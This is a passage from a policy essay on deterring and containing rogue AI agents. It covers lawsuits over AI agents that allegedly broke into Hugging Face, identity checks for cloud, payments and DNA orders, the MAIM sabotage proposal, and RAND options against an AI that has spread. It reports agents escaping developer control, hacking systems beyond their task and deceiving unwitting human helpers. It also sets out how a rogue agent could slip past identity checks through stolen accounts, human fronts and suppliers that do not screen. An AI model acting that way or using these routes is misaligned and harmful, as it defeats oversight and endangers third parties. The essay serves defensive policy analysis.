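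Victims may choose not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action "at this time", though he also asked lawmakers to update the legal framework. If the best-placed plaintiff doesn't sue, q falls even when attribution is clear.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered who is responsible for an AI agent's access to a website. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop for users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. In March a district court had ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that Amazon had not authorized the access even if its customers had.

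The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". An agent therefore cannot "access" a computer under the CFAA, and the judges found that Perplexity's users had done so instead. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

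On that reasoning, the user may be the one who faces liability when an agent oversteps. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Under a rule like the Ninth Circuit's, a court might treat the user as the person who accessed the system, although he would presumably deny intending a hack.

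The ruling does not settle liability for the July intrusions. The judges relied on the fact that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of its user and Perplexity's servers, in a passage quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). No outside customer directed OpenAI's agents. OpenAI developed them, ran them and set their task, so if they were a tool, they were OpenAI's tool. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not rule out treating a developer as the one who accessed a computer. The court also left tort claims open.

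### Lawsuits since September, and AB 316

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed a case against it in a California state court on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access to Hugging Face's systems "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST was not hacked itself, so it relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law and argues that it had to divert work and resources to the incident. It wants a court order (an injunction) forbidding OpenAI to cause such access again, rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

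LASST also relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to do so. The word "causes" fits an agent's developer better than the federal wording does. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim under the same state statute, but California's courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

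OpenAI cannot defend itself in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach simply by blaming its agents. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law does not make anyone strictly liable, and the plaintiff still has to prove a claim. Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share the responsibility, according to the Independent Tribune. The law applies to civil cases and leaves federal criminal law unchanged.

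California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court accepts that figure, OpenAI will find it hard to present the July escape as a freak accident. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the state is singling out one company over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

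The penalties may matter less than the other remedies. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $2,500 per proven violation. Even if a court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction as a violation, which seems unlikely, the total would be about $44 million. Bonta also wants the court to take any profits from the risky practices and order OpenAI to change those practices. Such an order could protect third parties more directly than a fine, because it would specify what the company must do.

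### Incidents nobody has to report

A victim who never learns of a break-in cannot sue over it, and two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A legal duty to report incidents would make liability more likely in such cases. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents. But according to Booth, the duty covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below that threshold.

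Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version New York's legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident, but that after lobbying by OpenAI and others, the final version did not. European rules may require more disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI reported the incident to both the European Commission's AI Office and the public.

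High reporting thresholds weaken liability because developers often hold the only evidence. OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident publicly in July and faced two lawsuits over it by mid-November. Another developer might conclude that staying silent is safer, unless the law also penalizes silence. Reporting smaller incidents would also help courts decide what a reasonable developer should have foreseen.

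### Where the threat to developers runs out

Courts can take only what a defendant owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of this from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. The precaution would reduce expected harm to society by $500 million but save the developer only $10 million in expected damages, because bankruptcy caps its losses at $20 billion. Even a developer certain to lose in court would skip it. A company with few assets would have even less reason to prevent a disaster.

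Compulsory insurance could raise the cap and give insurers a reason to inspect the developer's precautions. Courts could also award extra damages for small incidents that might easily have become large ones, while the company can still pay. Managers could also be held personally liable. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to Floridians. These measures would not raise a trillion dollars, but prevention only requires that the people making decisions stand to lose enough to take care.

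Jurisdiction also limits liability. A court can enforce a fine against a foreign developer that has offices, customers or bank accounts in its territory, but it can do little to one that has none. The five PLA officers whom US prosecutors charged in 2014 were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. A government can also protect a developer it considers strategically useful.

Open-weight models make it harder to decide who should be liable. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud, and the agent then harms another company. The model's developer, the cloud provider and the business all contributed. If an anonymous user removed the model's safeguards, the most blameworthy party may be impossible to find or unable to pay damages. The developer can take care before releasing the weights but cannot recall them afterwards. Heavy liability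 might therefore persuade developers not to publish weights, which would deprive some defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to decipher its attacker's commands when commercial models refused.

The threat of liability can help prevent a rogue AI by making developers test more carefully, but only if the threat exists before the escape. After an escape, liability may still give the developer a reason to help with the search, share what it knows about the model's weaknesses and limit further damage. That incentive disappears once the damages exceed everything the developer owns, and liability never affects the AI's own choices.

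### People the agent still needs

An AI may need people to rent premises, handle laboratory equipment, receive parcels or move money, and those people can be imprisoned. Becker's reasoning about offenders applies to them too. Suppose an agent offers someone $10,000 for an illegal job that carries a 20 percent chance of a penalty they consider as bad as losing $100,000. The expected penalty is $20,000, so a calculating helper would refuse $10,000 but accept $25,000. The threat of punishment therefore raises the price of help, which hinders an agent with little money more than one that has stolen a large sum.

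Recruiting is also risky for the agent, because each person it approaches may refuse, demand more or call the police. A plan that needs several willing accomplices can fail if one of them talks. Deterring accomplices works even if the agent is indifferent to punishment, because it deprives the agent of labour it needs, at least until robots or hijacked machines can do the same work.

The threat of punishment does not deter helpers who don't know what they are helping with. An agent can pose as an employer, split a job into harmless-looking pieces or invent colleagues, as one did in the AISI tests. The software maintainer it targeted refused its code, but someone more trusting might have helped without knowingly breaking any law. Punishing such helpers as if they had intended harm would be unfair and useless. A negligence rule can cover those who should have asked more questions. It matters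 most for businesses that sell computing power or dangerous materials, since they can check who is buying before they supply anything.

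## Identity checks on customers and AI agents

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks usually make customers traceable and block some sales. If a customer attacks somebody after a cloud company has recorded their passport number, the police can use it to investigate, but this deters only attackers who fear the consequences. If the company refuses anyone without a valid passport, those people can't use its computers, whether or not they fear the police.

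In the earlier worked example, an attack was worth −15 to someone facing a penalty of 200 and a 30 percent chance of capture. Suppose the attacker has to buy something first, and the seller's records double the chance of capture to 60 percent. The attack is then worth −75 to that person, but still 45 to an attacker with nothing to lose. If the seller instead keeps no records but refuses 19 out of 20 buyers who mean harm, the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.025, and the attack is worth 2.5 − 5 = −2.5 even without a penalty.

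Identity documents don't show what a buyer intends. A human attacker with a clean record and a genuine passport will pass the check, so only the fear of being traced might stop them. A rogue AI may fail the check because it has no passport, even if its order looks harmless. Refusing unidentified buyers can therefore work better against a rogue AI than against a determined person, as long as the AI can't use someone else's identity.

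### Cloud computing and payments

Opening an account with a large cloud provider takes little more than a working payment card or bank account. Business customers also supply details such as a tax number. These checks mainly ensure that the provider gets paid, although the records can also help investigators.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed stricter checks. The law firm Blank Rome explains that US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to run written identification programs like those of banks and report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identification programs would make customers traceable, and the Commerce Department could restrict or ban service to particular foreign customers or countries.

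AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as not enacted in March 2025, and cloud companies apparently had no general know-your-customer duty in late 2026. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call in December for a government mandate requiring cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behavior.

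A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies these as companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that companies could otherwise avoid limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips remotely in a third country.

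This rule can deny supply to a customer who does not fear punishment, but it would rarely affect a rogue AI. It applies only above the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and it depends on where the customer's company has its headquarters. An agent that rented 50 chips through a company in Ohio would fall outside the rule on both counts.

Banks have stricter duties. US law already requires them to verify customers and to identify the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company) of companies that open accounts. On 17 November 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, proposed to relax part of this duty. EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would make permanent an existing exemption from repeated checks on company owners when customers open accounts. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes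 Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three key changes, some of them related to immigration status.

Fewer repeated checks would save honest businesses time. They could also help an attacker who takes over an established company and its bank accounts, unless the bank notices the change of ownership another way.

### Who is ordering DNA, and what they are ordering

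DNA synthesis companies make custom DNA from a sequence that the customer sends. Laboratories use it in ordinary research, including vaccine development, but someone could also try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In customer screening, the company verifies the buyer's name, checks that they belong to a real institution and may ask about the purpose of their research. In sequence screening, software compares the requested DNA with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and flags a match, whether the order came from a professor, a criminal or an AI agent.

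Customer screening lets a DNA synthesis company trace its customers and refuse some of them, like the checks on cloud customers. Sequence screening is much closer to an actor-agnostic defense, but it still relies partly on identity. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a flagged sequence, so the company can't refuse every match. Someone has to decide whether the customer should have it, and an attacker with a convincing institutional identity may still get approval.

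In a study published in *Science* in 2025, researchers led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz tested how well the screening tools that DNA suppliers use detect harmful proteins redesigned by AI. Working only on computers, they generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran the matching DNA sequences through the tools, which could not detect the variants reliably. After developers updated them, the tools flagged, on average, about 97 percent of the variants that looked most likely to keep their harmful function.

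That figure depends on a computer estimate of which proteins would work, because the team did not make them in a laboratory. An attacker would also still have to turn the DNA into something harmful, so a 3 percent miss rate doesn't mean that 3 percent of attacks would succeed.

Suppliers can do much worse than the best software. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised test orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The two results measure different things, but together they suggest that improving the software will achieve little unless suppliers use it properly and act on its warnings.

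On 5 November 2026, the United States adopted a stricter policy that will take full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will test both the systems and the suppliers with simulated attacks.

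The policy also requires suppliers to verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Screening systems will send these reports directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The records and reports help investigators trace a buyer, while screening lets a supplier refuse an order before shipping any DNA.

Laboratories can also print DNA themselves on benchtop synthesizers, without placing an order that a supplier could check. Under the new policy, these machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Blocking a job therefore no longer depends on a salesperson's judgement of the customer.

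A university that violates the policy can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier. It points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future administration could revise the current policy.

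*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares US policy with similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks that American requirements could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep selling in the US market. This seems plausible for suppliers that want American customers, but the requirements would not affect those that sell only elsewhere.

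### Identifiers for AI agents and proof of personhood

KYC checks are designed for customers who are people or companies. As AI agents start to buy things for people, sellers also need to know whom an agent is acting for. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call a link between everything an AI does and a responsible human "thin" identity, and compare it with KYC rules in finance. "Thick" identity would distinguish the agents themselves, as stable entities with their own goals, so that the law could reward or punish them directly.

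Arbel and colleagues use an imagined case to show why even a thin identity is hard to establish. In 2030, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who ran the one that approved the setup. That agent gave a name and a build number, but anyone can make those up.

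A digital certificate would be harder to fake. Arbel and colleagues propose a system in which each action would carry a certificate identifying a legal entity with a known human owner. This entity would be a new kind of company that could hold assets and be run by AIs. The AI in charge could give other agents limited permissions, for instance to sign one type of contract. A seller would check the certificate before accepting an order, and a court could later trace the order to the owner. The system would need new law, and Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

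Certificates of this kind mainly help trace agents, and a rogue AI has no reason to show one. They would stop it from making a purchase only if sellers refused to serve agents without certificates. Even then, the AI could pretend to be a human customer.

Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to prevent AI systems from passing as people. *Personhood Credentials* (Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes one design. An issuer, such as a government office, first confirms that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from that issuer. The person can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a valid credential, without revealing their name or letting websites link their accounts. The website can also limit each person to one account. The design assumes that AI systems can't appear in person as a human being or break the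 cryptography.

Personhood credentials therefore let a website exclude AI agents while revealing almost nothing about the people it admits. This protects privacy, but it also makes it hard to identify a person who has lent a credential to an agent. The limit of one credential per person helps contain the problem, because an agent would need to borrow credentials from a thousand people to open a thousand accounts.

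World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, already issues a credential of this general type to people whose irises it has scanned. But a general legal requirement to use personhood credentials or AI agent certificates for online services is still a proposal.

### A rogue AI as a customer

An AI agent that has left its developer's machines has to rent computers, buy them, steal access to them or persuade somebody to provide them. Renting and buying require money, and moving money usually requires an account. An agent that fails identity checks for both computing and payments may be unable to keep running or copy itself further, even if no threat of punishment could change its behavior.

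A cloud provider can also refuse a customer before supplying anything, whereas in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the two companies needed nine days to establish whose agents were responsible. The provider can still close an account later without knowing who is behind it, as long as it can see that the account is doing harm.

Current identity checks were not designed for AI agents. A 2026 study of agents that could run long hacking campaigns on their own recommends know-your-customer (KYC) procedures made specifically for them. These would verify who deployed an agent, look for signs of tampering, and confirm that the agent was still acting in its deployer's interest. The last check is the hardest, but it matters because a rogue agent might still hold valid credentials from the company that lost control of it. Verifying the company's identity would then show where the agent came from,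 but not whether the company still controlled it.

The study proposes stricter checks as payments grow larger or as the AI models on offer become better at hacking. Payment companies could allow only registered agents to open accounts or to move sums above a threshold, and a similar rule could apply when an agent converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Companies that sell access to AI models should ask for more than a payment card. Some already do. OpenAI, for example, has required a government ID from organisations that want to use certain advanced models.

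The study also proposes a graduated response for cloud providers. At the first signs of trouble, they could suspend an agent's credentials or slow down its chips. With strong evidence of a major danger, they could physically cut the power, cooling or network connection. These later steps are incapacitation. Identity-check records can help a provider identify which accounts to shut down.

According to the study, such agents will always need computing power, but it may not remain a bottleneck. If AI models become more efficient and chips become more widespread, an agent could run on hardware that no large provider controls. Checks on the large clusters used to train advanced models are likely to work for longer, because fewer companies own such clusters.

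### Stolen accounts, human fronts and sellers who don't check

An identity check when an account is opened cannot show who is using it a year later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used exposed credentials to act through other people's accounts. If an agent takes over a cloud customer's account, the customer has already passed every check and will be billed for what the agent uses. Repeating the checks before unusually large orders would help, but it would delay honest customers.

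Hijacking a computer avoids the need to buy computing power, so only better security on that computer would stop it. The July agents did not need to buy any either, because they ran on OpenAI's hardware. KYC checks limit an agent that has to deal with strangers, but do little about one that misuses resources its developer has already provided.

An agent can also hire a person with a real passport to open an account. Tracing becomes useful again here because it raises the price of help. In the earlier example, a helper who faced a 20 percent chance of a $100,000 penalty wanted at least $20,000. If opening the account in their own name raises that chance to 50 percent, they will want at least $50,000. An unwitting helper will not demand this premium, though. A company set up to hide its owner can also make the person behind an account harder to find.

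The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists stolen credentials and shell companies among the weaknesses of identity checks on buyers of biological materials and equipment. It also warns that standards and enforcement vary greatly between countries. Checks on users of AI models raise privacy concerns and may exclude people with legitimate reasons to stay anonymous. These problems grow as more products require checks, which is a reason to reserve the strictest checks for large computing orders and dangerous materials.

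Uneven coverage is probably the most serious limit on refusal. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 goal for more than 80 percent of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers. They also want 90 percent of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80 percent of suppliers screen, that their screening never fails, and that a buyer chooses suppliers at random. In five attempts, the buyer has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one supplier that doesn't screen.

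Monrad and colleagues therefore add a goal they call strategic ambiguity, which means that published policies should leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through. A person risks being reported to the police with each wrong guess. An AI agent that punishment can't deter risks only some time and the account it used, so ambiguity protects less against it unless suppliers share their reports fast enough to block its next order.

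The same problem affects computing and payments. If a large American cloud company refuses an agent, the agent could try a small foreign provider, buy chips from a shop, or pay through a decentralized cryptocurrency service that asks for no identification. But larger services are more likely to follow the rules, and they offer the most computing power and money. A rule that covers only them would therefore still slow an agent down and limit its growth, even if the agent could get a small amount elsewhere.

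## Retaliation against states and against an AI's hardware

A threat to retaliate against a government can succeed without anyone carrying it out, because the government may decide that its plan isn't worth the retaliation. A strike on the computers that a rogue AI runs on could help even if threats don't deter the AI, but how much it helps depends on how many of those computers it disables.

### What the target has to believe

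Retaliation needs a known target, and the threat of it must meet Schelling's conditions for effectiveness, which include clarity, credibility and an assurance that those who comply won't be punished. NSI's *What Deters and Why* (2018) summarises a talk by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, whose 12 variables for successful deterrence also cover the aggressor's initial motivation.

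The assurance matters because a threat fails if the target expects to be punished regardless of what it does. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more severe and believable also undermine the assurance. For example, a country that moves bombers towards a rival's border shows that it is serious, but the rival may conclude that it will be attacked even if it complies.

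Suppose the attacker in the earlier worked example, for whom an attack was worth −15, also expects a 10 percent chance of incurring the penalty of 200 even if it holds back. Holding back is then worth −20, so attacking becomes the better choice, even though the defender's threat is as strong as before.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest current proposal for using such threats against AI development. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return.

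Under MAIM, the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any project that might give the other lasting dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project would endanger other countries because a rival that kept control of its AI could subdue them, and an AI that escaped control could threaten everyone.

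The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would start by reading developers' messages and studying their facilities. Saboteurs could then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or nearby power plants would come next, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. In the last and most severe step, a government would attack many data centres at once or threaten things unrelated to AI.

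Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development with no human involvement. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates this with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments already live under MAIM, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain their escalation ladders, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections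 that separate ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable to each other's missiles.

This last measure conflicts somewhat with another part of the same strategy, which is to improve security so that terrorists can't steal powerful models. A weakness that lets a rival's intelligence agency sabotage a training run might also let a criminal or a rogue AI into the same network.

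### Whether sabotage would be enough

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence, doubts that MAIM would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. They concern whether there is a clear red line that outsiders can monitor, whether the deterrer can and would act if it is crossed, and whether the government being deterred weighs costs and benefits and would find that the threat outweighs the gains.

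Abecassis considers the red line the biggest problem. Waiting until AI systems do all the research leaves rivals very little time to respond. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step may seem to justify an attack, and a model trained to write ordinary software may also get better at AI research. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model can do, and foreign spies have less information. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, since a government can't tie a threat to a line it can't yet monitor.

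Sabotage might also delay a project without stopping it. Developers who notice a spoiled training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian nuclear centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis took part in or knew of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not seen even physical strikes halt AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

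If sabotage causes only delay, the deterrer has to threaten something worse. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1,000, has a 50 percent chance of winning, and would spend 20 on racing, so that racing is worth 480 to it. If sabotage cuts the chance to 30 percent, racing is still worth 280, so the deterrer would need to add an expected penalty of more than 280, perhaps by threatening the rival's power grid or armed forces. Abecassis worries about this shift from denial to punishment because punishment usually carries more risk of escalation. He would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

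Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. A government would disable a project that looked like an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack and then tracing the culprit. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

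Vague red lines can frighten a rival, but they also make it less sure that restraint will keep it safe. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a government loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the heaviest threats should target especially risky methods, such as recursion, so that a government can keep developing AI in safer ways. This would give it a good reason to avoid the risky methods, but only if both sides can tell them from the safer ones, which Abecassis doubts.

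Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to race. Protecting a project from sabotage takes money and time, and a government that fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate reveals its intentions. They hope MAIM can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments have better ways to verify an agreement. This aim is more modest than permanent deterrence, and MIRI's criticisms weaken it less.

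It is uncertain whether either government would carry out such threats. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but unlike Iran, both main parties to MAIM have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. However, Rendall and colleagues think governments might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

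Better computer security could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes. A government that detected a recursion would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing.

### A threat to governments, not to the AI

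MAIM is meant to deter a government from building a dangerous AI or letting a company build one. The AI takes no part in the government's decision, and the proposal doesn't depend on what the AI wants. If the threat succeeds, nobody builds the AI. If it fails and the AI escapes, threatening the government can no longer prevent that, although the government might still help search for the AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that deterrence works only on some actors. They write that MAIM needs dangerous AI capabilities to be "restricted to rational actors", and they want to limit what terrorists can do rather than rely on threats. The same reasoning applies to a rogue AI, since nobody knows what it values or whether it would respond to a threat.

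A missile aimed at a data centre threatens the government that owns the building, and can also destroy a dangerous AI that exists only on the machines inside. Once the AI has copied itself elsewhere, the strike would still hurt the government but might barely affect the AI.

An AI could also use governments to protect itself. Rendall and colleagues repeat researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Destroying the AI's computers would then mean attacking the country that sheltered them. Deterrence would become useful again, because that government would still have something to lose even if the AI did not.

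### Three ways to strike a rogue AI worldwide

RAND has studied what a government could do after an escape. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Michael Vermeer, who worked on that report, looked at more drastic measures in a separate RAND paper.

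Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He assesses three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, and local steps such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks both are likely to be critical to a wider strategy.

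The most destructive measure is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. One warhead would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads.

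The damage to people could easily exceed the damage to the AI. The pulses might wreck power grids while leaving shielded computers or robots intact, and people would lose equipment they needed to fight back. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike and respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. One method targets the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send traffic. For this, the United States would need control of nearly all the largest network providers, many of them foreign. Another method targets the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in US territory, and the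 other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes the domain name system an easier target, but most lookups would keep working for about a day from stored records, and the AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Governments could also disconnect internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. A shutdown by any of these methods would also disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. It would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

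Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. These tools would do less direct damage than the other two options, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work, but they remain highly speculative. A tightly restricted hunter/killer AI may lose to an unrestricted rogue AI, and one with more freedom could itself escape control. The hunter/killer AI's main advantage would be computing power, because governments could give it entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

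### Reaching every copy

These measures are forms of incapacitation, so they don't require the AI to fear anything. But they have to do far more damage than a punishment would. Destroying 99 percent of a country's data centres would be a devastating punishment. An AI that lost 99 percent of its 1,000 working copies would still have 10, and one might be enough to start again. Even if defenders had a 99.9 percent chance of disabling each copy, independently of the others, they would have only a 37 percent chance of disabling all 1,000.

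Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe how an autonomous hacking agent could make this worse. It could split itself across machines in several countries and replace any parts that defenders removed. Defenders might never know whether they had found every part. Dubber and Lazar knew of no such agent in use, but they think governments have a motive to build one as a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the country's leadership. Automation would make the threat of retaliation more believable, but people might be unable to recall the agent.

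Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that spreading out would limit the AI's performance, because connections would be slow and distant machines would have to be synchronised. Moving large models between networks might also reveal the AI, although thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected in time.

Defenders don't have to catch every copy at once if they can remove copies faster than the AI makes new ones. Suppose the number of copies doubles every week. If defenders remove 60 percent of them at the end of each week, the number falls by 20 percent a week and the AI gradually dies out. If they remove only 40 percent, the number grows by 20 percent a week. Slowing the AI's copying could therefore be valuable even though it deletes nothing, as long as defenders keep removing copies.

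Shutting an AI down is much easier before it spreads. The agents that attacked Hugging Face still depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them without damaging anyone else's. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Because powerful models run on many machines at once, companies are combining tools that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. Vermeer also wants governments to agree on local, regional and national responses before a crisis, while they still have time to negotiate.

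## Threats and incentives aimed at the AI agent itself

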